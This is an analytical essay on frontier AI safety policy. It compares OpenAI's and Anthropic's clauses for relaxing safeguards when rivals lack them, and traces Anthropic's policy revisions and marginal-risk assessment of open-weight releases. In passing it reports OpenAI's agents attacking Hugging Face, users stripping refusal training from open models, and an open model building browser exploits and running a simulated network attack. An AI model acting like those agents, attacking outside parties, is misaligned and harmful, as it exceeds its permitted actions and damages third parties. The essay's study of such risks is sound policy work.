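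Faster chips explain much of these increases. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 corresponds to 112,000 six years later, and a fixed limit would eventually have covered ordinary office computers. The increases are therefore weak evidence of a race to the bottom. The 1996 decision is better evidence that officials who want to relax a control may accept a claim that the technology is already available without checking it.

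Governments have agreed on common export rules to keep one country's sales from undermining another's controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies worked through a committee called CoCom, where any member could block another's request to export a restricted item to the Soviet bloc. CoCom ended in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, has common lists of restricted goods but lets each member decide on its own sales. For the more sensitive goods, a member that approves a sale should tell the others if one of them has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years. This lets members see when they have been undercut, though it does not stop the sale. Common rules seem to have had some effect on computer exports, since the foreign competitors that GAO identified mostly worked under restrictions like the American ones.

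The 1979 Act also required a president who wanted to keep a control despite foreign availability to negotiate with the supplying countries to end that availability. If the talks had not succeeded after six months, or eighteen if he extended them, the government had to drop the licence requirement. An AI company could adopt a similar rule and ask a rival to restore its safeguards before relaxing its own. Competition law may restrict what companies can agree on, so a government might have to lead the talks.

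## OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on rivals without safeguards

In 2023 Anthropic refused to treat other companies' language models as a reason to lower a model's safety level. By May 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both had policies that allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a rival had no such safeguards. OpenAI still measured risk against a fixed baseline of 2021, and Anthropic against one of 2023, so a rival's new model couldn't bring one of theirs back below a threshold for biological weapons. It could only allow the company to reduce the safeguards that the threshold required, which has the same effect on attackers and honest users as lowering the model's level.

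### Anthropic's footnote on policy changes

Anthropic's clause is in footnote 17 of version 2.2 of its policy, attached to the rule for amending the policy. If a rival has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

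This footnote probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024, because the changelog lists no change to it in versions 2.1 and 2.2. Anthropic did not include it among the notable changes in version 2.0 either, although the new footnote allowed much of what the 2023 footnote was meant to prevent.

Anthropic assumed that its own contribution would be small and did not require anyone to check this. The assumption is doubtful when the rival is only about to pass the threshold. In the earlier example of three companies with equal models, the first to drop its safeguards adds 0.09 successful attacks a year, and the others then add nothing. If Anthropic acted on a forecast and the rival then delayed its release or added filters, Anthropic would be the first to drop its safeguards and would add the 0.09 attacks a year.

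The footnote also set no minimum for the safeguards that would remain. The main protection was that Anthropic would have had to get the board's approval for an amendment and publish the new version before it took effect.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI was more specific. In a section of its April 2025 framework called "Marginal risk", it considers a rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on four conditions:

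- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI could check some of a rival's safeguards from outside by sending the rival's public model the same dangerous requests it uses on its own models and counting the refusals. But a rival may also monitor accounts, ban suspicious users and report them to the police, and outsiders see little of that. Security for the model's weights is even harder to observe. A company could therefore show that a rival's model answers dangerous questions without showing that the rival lacks comparable safeguards overall.

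The condition on overall risk is the most important and the hardest to meet. OpenAI would have to compare the risk if it keeps its safeguards as they are with the risk if it relaxes them, given that the rival's unguarded model is available either way. If every attacker can already use the rival's model and gains nothing from a second one, relaxing the safeguards adds no risk. If each unguarded model helps only a random half of the ten groups in the earlier example, the rival's model brings the risk to 0.055 successes a year, and an unguarded model from OpenAI would add another 0.0225, an increase of about 41 per cent. But OpenAI would have to keep some safeguards. If these stopped two-thirds of the groups that would otherwise get help, the increase would be 0.0075, or about 14 per cent. OpenAI doesn't say whether an increase of that size would be "meaningful".

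An uplift trial could test part of the claim by comparing people who have only the rival's model with people who have both. But showing that two groups do equally well takes many participants. Suppose a fifth of novices succeed with the rival's model alone, and OpenAI's model adds nothing. Researchers would then need about 790 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an increase of five percentage points, at the usual 5 per cent error rate. The total would be roughly ten times the number Hong and colleagues recruited for their laboratory trial. Even a trial of that size would not show how many attackers know about the rival's model, can pay for it or trust it.

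OpenAI probably couldn't prove that the overall risk would stay the same, but it might be able to make a reasonable case when the rival's model is cheap, popular and clearly more capable than its own. The framework requires only that OpenAI "assess" this, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, a single weak filter would satisfy the condition. Safeguards are also hard to rank on one scale, since a company can have better filters but worse security than its competitor. The condition does keep two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other if both promise to stay more protective than the other, because neither could use the other's reductions to justify going below the other's level. But a third company that made no such promise could still lead both to reduce their safeguards to just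 above its own level.

A reduction could also cover too much. OpenAI would adjust the safeguards for a capability area, such as biology, and its High level covers everything from the High threshold up to Critical. OpenAI could therefore cite a rival's model that barely reaches High as the reason to relax protections on its own model that is much better at virology. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but unfortunately it is hard to test.

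### Routes that need no announcement

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any of these conditions. Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Under the framework, the group has to consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence about their safeguards.

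This could make the group stricter or more lenient. If a rival lacks safeguards, the group's members might conclude that extra filters would achieve little and recommend releasing a model with fewer of them. OpenAI would not have to announce that the rival had influenced the decision, or keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It would normally publish information about the safeguards for a model beyond the High threshold, but readers might not be able to tell what those safeguards would have been without the rival's influence.

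Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy could be read as allowing something similar. To meet the ASL-3 standard for use of a model, Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". The policy gave no date for those tools. It mentioned 2023 only in defining the capability threshold, and this test was for the safeguards a model needs after crossing that threshold. On a literal reading, a rival's chatbot without safeguards is an available tool, so its release would have made the ASL-3 test easier to pass. Anthropic may not have intended this, but the policy did not rule it out.

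### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which moved the comparison with rivals from a footnote to the main text. Anthropic cited three problems as its reasons for the rewrite.

Anthropic had found capability thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results were weak evidence for doing so.

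The political climate had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety had been slow. Finally, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described a security standard against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

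Anthropic instead separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development and published risk reports. Anthropic says it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

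The reason Anthropic gives in version 3.0 is a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that its previous policy had aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. This is not quite accurate, because footnote 17 of that policy made an exception for this situation.

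### What Anthropic has to disclose

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It has to estimate the absolute risk that remains from each main danger after its safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the risks overall. It also promises to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, the report must cover four more topics:

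- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, now and in the future;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits come from keeping its existing models available or developing more capable ones;
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

These disclosures would be useful because readers could see both the absolute risk and the excuse for accepting it. However, Anthropic itself judges the industry-wide risk, and if it decides that the risk is moderate, it can mention competitors without covering the four topics.

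The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the trust more power than it had under version 2.2, which only required the board to consult the trust. A comparison that played a minor role would require the disclosures but not this approval, and the policy doesn't explain how to tell a minor role from a major one.

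Outside checks are weaker. Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review in other cases. Anthropic doesn't have to get one just because it relies on marginal risk, even though comparisons with competitors are likely to involve confidential information. Since July, Anthropic has had to share the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Previously, it shared the report with all staff who had regular clearance.

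### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy sets out commitments that depend on competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

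| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
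| At least one close competitor can't make that argument | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, though it would not necessarily delay a release for this.

One careless competitor is enough to put Anthropic in the third row of the table, even if four others have excellent safeguards, because the commitment in the second row requires strong arguments from every competitor. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because the appendix requires Anthropic to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack such evidence. Under version 2.2, by contrast, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

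In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, and version 3.1 added that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases outside the appendix. A company with a close rival would find this statement of intent easier to set aside than a commitment.

### How the clauses differ

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
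|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a comparison with rivals to go ahead |
| Evidence | No standard given | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk would not meaningfully rise | An analysis of rivals' models and safeguards, with no standard of proof |
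| Who approves | The board, after consulting the trust | Nobody named in the clause; company leaders normally decide on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee | The board and the trust if the comparison plays a major role; otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the company discloses | The amended policy and an acknowledgement of overall risk | The reduction, and information showing that its safeguards exceed the rival's | A risk report with four extra topics, possibly redacted |
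| Lowest permitted safeguards | None given | More protective than the rival's | At least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons; no fixed minimum for models that automate research |

OpenAI's clause is the best of the three on evidence, while Anthropic's version 3.4 has the strongest rule on approval. Version 3.4 also sets the firmest minimum protections against biological weapons, because Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's clause lets the company remove safeguards it would otherwise require, whereas the clause in version 3.4 mainly lets Anthropic proceed with a more advanced model even if the safeguards it recommends for the industry are not in place.

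In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause and doesn't list conditions as OpenAI's does. Meta may not need such a clause. If a rival's model without safeguards already made a threat scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model was not essential to the scenario and so did not merit the critical grade.

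### Whether a pause would make things worse

Anthropic's argument is plausible when a pause would have no effect on anyone else. If a careful company stops for a year and its competitors don't, the world still gets the dangerous models but loses a year of the careful company's research. This supports staying at the frontier much more than it supports removing a filter from an existing model, since a company can usually keep the filter and still do research. Anthropic's decision to keep its ASL-3 protections fits this distinction better than footnote 17 did.

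The argument also assumes that other companies' risks are "unavoidable". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a reason to doubt this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI. When new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this kind of influence a race to the top.

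If Anthropic's safeguards influence its rivals' safeguards as much as Amodei believes, a marginal risk analysis that treats rivals' safeguards as fixed understates the effect of Anthropic lowering its own. This influence is probably weaker on a company that has already decided to ignore safety, which is the kind of company the clauses cover.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy itself in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. This bears on the collective-action argument, because a company that paused and fell slightly behind would keep much of its influence and lose less than Anthropic suggests. The loss would be larger if the company fell so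 far behind that it could no longer study the most dangerous models or pay its researchers.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a more direct complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied at length with a list of decisions that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delay of Mythos.

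Calvin is largely right about the text. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards or equivalent interim measures in place, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It also had to pause training comparable models until its security was good enough. Version 3 has no such unconditional rule, and its promises to delay depend on competitors. However, footnote 17 had already allowed Anthropic to lower those requirements because of a rival. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but they don't replace a rule that would apply even when it was less willing to do so.

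### The position in December 2026

OpenAI has been rewriting its framework since the summer, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. An overhead that large would make a clause about rivals without safeguards more tempting to use.

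As far as is known, OpenAI had not published the rewrite by early December. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 update. The marginal-risk section in that update is therefore the latest known version, though OpenAI could change or drop it in the rewrite.

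OpenAI's recent decisions have mostly tightened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes pauses in internal training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It accepts that the new requirements slow its releases. These measures mainly address models that act against their instructions, so in principle OpenAI could still relax its protections against misuse by customers.

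The latest known version of Anthropic's policy is 3.4, from July 2026. It keeps version 3.0's wording of the marginal-risk clause, along with the statement that the situation Anthropic feared, in which careless rivals outpace a company that pauses, "has not yet arisen". In its August risk report, Anthropic bases at least part of its case on absolute risk rather than comparisons to rivals. On the danger that its models might secretly work against people, it argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low.

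A report from November is harder to interpret. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its stock market listing. It does not specify which part, and several could fit, including the requirements for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic paused general releases that month, which suggests it was tightening its safeguards.

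Neither company is known to have invoked its clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its marginal-risk section, since the company would have had to acknowledge the reduction publicly. It is weaker evidence about the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary decisions, which a rival's model could have influenced without any announcement.

Anthropic's February rewrite is the closest precedent. The company never announced that a rival had met the conditions in footnote 17, and it kept its existing ASL-3 protections. But it replaced its unconditional commitments for future models with weaker ones, partly because of what competitors might do.

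## Open-weight models and the marginal-risk test

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote clauses about rivals without safeguards, but outsiders often can't tell whether a rival has any. They can tell much more easily when a developer publishes its model's weights, because users can remove the refusal training and run their copies where the developer can't screen requests, ban anyone or withdraw the model.

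Open-weight models are therefore the hardest case for a safety level based on marginal risk. A company that relaxes the filters on a closed model too soon can restore them, but a developer can't take back published weights, so its decision has to remain right after defences lapse or users connect the model to better tools. The release also changes the baseline for later models, because it includes the released model unless evaluators deliberately leave it out.

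*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to show that risk can grow after release. The model's stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical once someone gets past its refusals, and further training by users can weaken its protections. The framework proposes that developers decide in advance what would trigger a retest, which could at least warn governments and defenders.

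### Six steps for judging a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step method, adapted from computer security, for judging the marginal risk of open models. The baseline can be existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. The table includes the paper's assessment of one danger, the use of open models to search for software flaws automatically.

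| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Their answer for software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers look for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How much risk there is without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools and need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them |
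| 3. Existing defences | How society limits the harm now | Layers of protection, defenders' own searches, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to the existing risk, given those defences | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model; developers of closed models can't reliably spot such misuse either |
| 5. Ease of defending | Whether new or better defences could offset the increase | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
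| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | What has to be true for the conclusion to hold | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that this marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images altered without the subject's consent, because people had already caused documented harm with open models and good defences seemed hard to find. The method can therefore provide reasons against a release as well as for it.

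The fifth step resembles the part of Anthropic's 2023 footnote about better defences, except that Anthropic would count improvements that had already happened, while Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to predict them. A developer that can't recall its model has to make some such prediction, but the prediction can easily be too optimistic. In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

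The assessment of software flaws is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from published fixes and its users were researchers, so this isn't quite the threat in the table, but it undermines the assumption that defenders will stay ahead. A low rating from 2024 applies to that year's models and is of little use in deciding what to publish now.

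Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk. Who bears the burden of proof matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't tighten the safeguards later if harm appears. Waiting for evidence before release is therefore more valuable for open models.

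Waiting also hurts researchers and small companies, who lose a model they could have adapted and run privately. The method does not weigh this loss against the risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it is therefore not a complete basis for release decisions, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The NTIA report and US policy since

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used marginal risk in its July 2024 report advising the government on open weights. President Biden had requested the report in an executive order. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that NTIA assessed the specific risks of open weights rather than the general risks of AI.

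NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and additional to the risk from weights already public. The last condition includes every past release in the baseline. That suits a government deciding whether to restrict future releases, since no restriction can affect copies people already have. But it also means the baseline rises with each release.

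NTIA advised against restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor them. The steps in Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* include measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones, and the possible responses include restrictions on access. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* explains that tracking closed models can provide early warning, because open models will probably have similar abilities "within months or years". Companies and other organisations gave NTIA estimates of this lag ranging from about six months to a year and a half, while Meta replied that no general estimate was possible.

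President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration first removed requirements for safety reviews of advanced models, but in June 2026 he ordered nominally voluntary reviews, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that in August the White House told American AI companies it would not test open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, under the new framework. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) added that the exclusion applied "at least for now". The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage as unclear.

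The White House favoured bans on particular Chinese open models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A ban could keep American companies from using a model, but an attacker who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

Some of the monitoring that NTIA wanted does take place. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese open models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the open model with the strongest cyber abilities when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) came out about a week before Moonshot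 planned to release the weights. Tests at that stage could inform a decision to hold a model back, but it was up to Moonshot to make that decision.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

OpenAI faced this decision with gpt-oss, two open-weight models released on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the most that a skilled, well-funded attacker could get out of the larger model in biology and cybersecurity. Testing only the version with refusal training would have revealed little about the risk. OpenAI also relied more on comparisons with existing models than it had for earlier releases, because it could do so little after releasing the weights.

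| Comparison model | Worst-case gpt-oss in biology | Worst-case gpt-oss in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Open: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Generally the most capable, often by small margins | Not compared |
| Closed: OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in outside tests | Worse |

Without the worst-case changes, gpt-oss performed about as well as at least one other open model on most of the biology tests. In cybersecurity, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them.

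OpenAI decided to publish the models partly because of these results and partly because of a judgement about absolute capability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the worst-case version did not reach the High threshold in either area. The comparison with o3 supported this conclusion, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. If gpt-oss had reached High, a small marginal risk would have been a much weaker justification for publishing. OpenAI's clause on rivals would have helped little, since it requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than the rival's.

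The evidence could overstate or understate the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI did not estimate the worst case for the other open models, so it probably understated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Test scores also leave out some of what makes a model useful to attackers, such as how easily they can run or adapt it.

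The result also depended on when gpt-oss was released. According to Epoch AI's records, the version of Qwen3 in the comparison came out on 25 July 2025, eleven days before gpt-oss. That version and Kimi K2 came out too late for the outside biology tests. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a month or two earlier, there would have been fewer strong open models to compare it with, and the same weights might have seemed to add more risk.

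### How small increases accumulate

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could bring publicly available models up to High or Critical without any single clear jump. Suppose the risk again starts at 0.01 successful attacks a year. Ten developers then release open models in turn, and each release raises the risk by 10 per cent over the level left by the previous one.

| Releases so far | Successes a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting year |
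|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.0146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.0161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.0259 | 10% | 159% |

Together the ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59), though no single increase looks large and the developers might not be able to detect their own contributions. If 20 per cent of novices succeed with the previous model, a 10 per cent improvement means 22 per cent succeed with the new one. An uplift trial would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, whereas Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total.

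Open models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability show a similar pattern, although the index measures ability, not risk. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2. Qwen3 scored 145.8 in July, DeepSeek-V3.2 146.5 in December and Kimi K2.5 148.2 in January 2026. In April, GLM-5.1 reached 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 151.6. No step was larger than 3.6 points, while each score's uncertainty range is roughly 9 to 11 points wide. The total rise over eleven months was 9.4 points, more than the gap of about 8 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

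A government could cap the increase in risk relative to a fixed reference year. If the cap were 50 per cent, the first four releases in the example would pass and the fifth would not. This is a little unfair to the fifth developer, whose model raises the risk by the same percentage as the first, but it keeps the total within the limit.

The larger problem arises when the limit comes too late. Suppose all ten models are already public and an eleventh developer wants to publish one exactly as capable as the tenth. People with the new model are 159 per cent more dangerous than people were in the reference year, so the rule forbids publishing it. But attackers can already use the tenth model, so the ban hurts only honest users who would have preferred the eleventh. This will happen more often the older the reference year is.

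A government could reduce this drawback by using both comparisons. Comparing with the fixed year would show whether total risk had grown too large, and comparing with current open models would show whether blocking a particular release could still help. The second comparison should include only models whose weights can no longer be withdrawn. If total risk is too high but the new model adds nothing to it, the remedy has to be better defences. The government could also move the reference year forward, but it would then no longer count the increase in risk up to that year, so it should first have to decide that the current total is acceptable.

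### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models catch up with closed models within months, which limits how long the closed models' safeguards remain useful. Epoch AI measures the delay with its general index and a separate index of cyber abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes AISI's own cyber tests.

| Published | Source | Ability | How far open models trailed |
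|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence.

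The delay may not keep shrinking. AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 was still far behind in July. It scored 32.2 per cent on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere.

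These delays limit how long a closed model's higher safety level stays useful. In the earlier example, a model without safeguards adds 0.09 successful attacks a year. If an equally capable open model appears after six months, perfect safeguards on the closed model prevent 0.045 successful attacks during those six months and none afterwards. At 10,000 deaths per successful attack, that still prevents 450 expected deaths, which could justify a lot of inconvenience for honest users. Defenders can also use the six months to patch their systems, so the safeguards may reduce the harm that the open model does later. Since a company keeps releasing stronger models, it nearly always has one that no open model yet matches.

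The safeguards could stay useful for longer in biology than in cybersecurity. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, and an open model that matches a closed one on average could still be worse at virology. Price is less of a barrier to attackers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices for running the models on their own servers, where the developers could still watch for misuse. An attacker who wanted complete privacy would have to pay for hardware.

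Collecting evidence for a downgrade can easily take longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones. About half a year passed between Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and its publication, which is long enough for an open model to match a closed one. A company that wants to lower a model's level may therefore be able to show that a public substitute exists before it can show that defences have improved.
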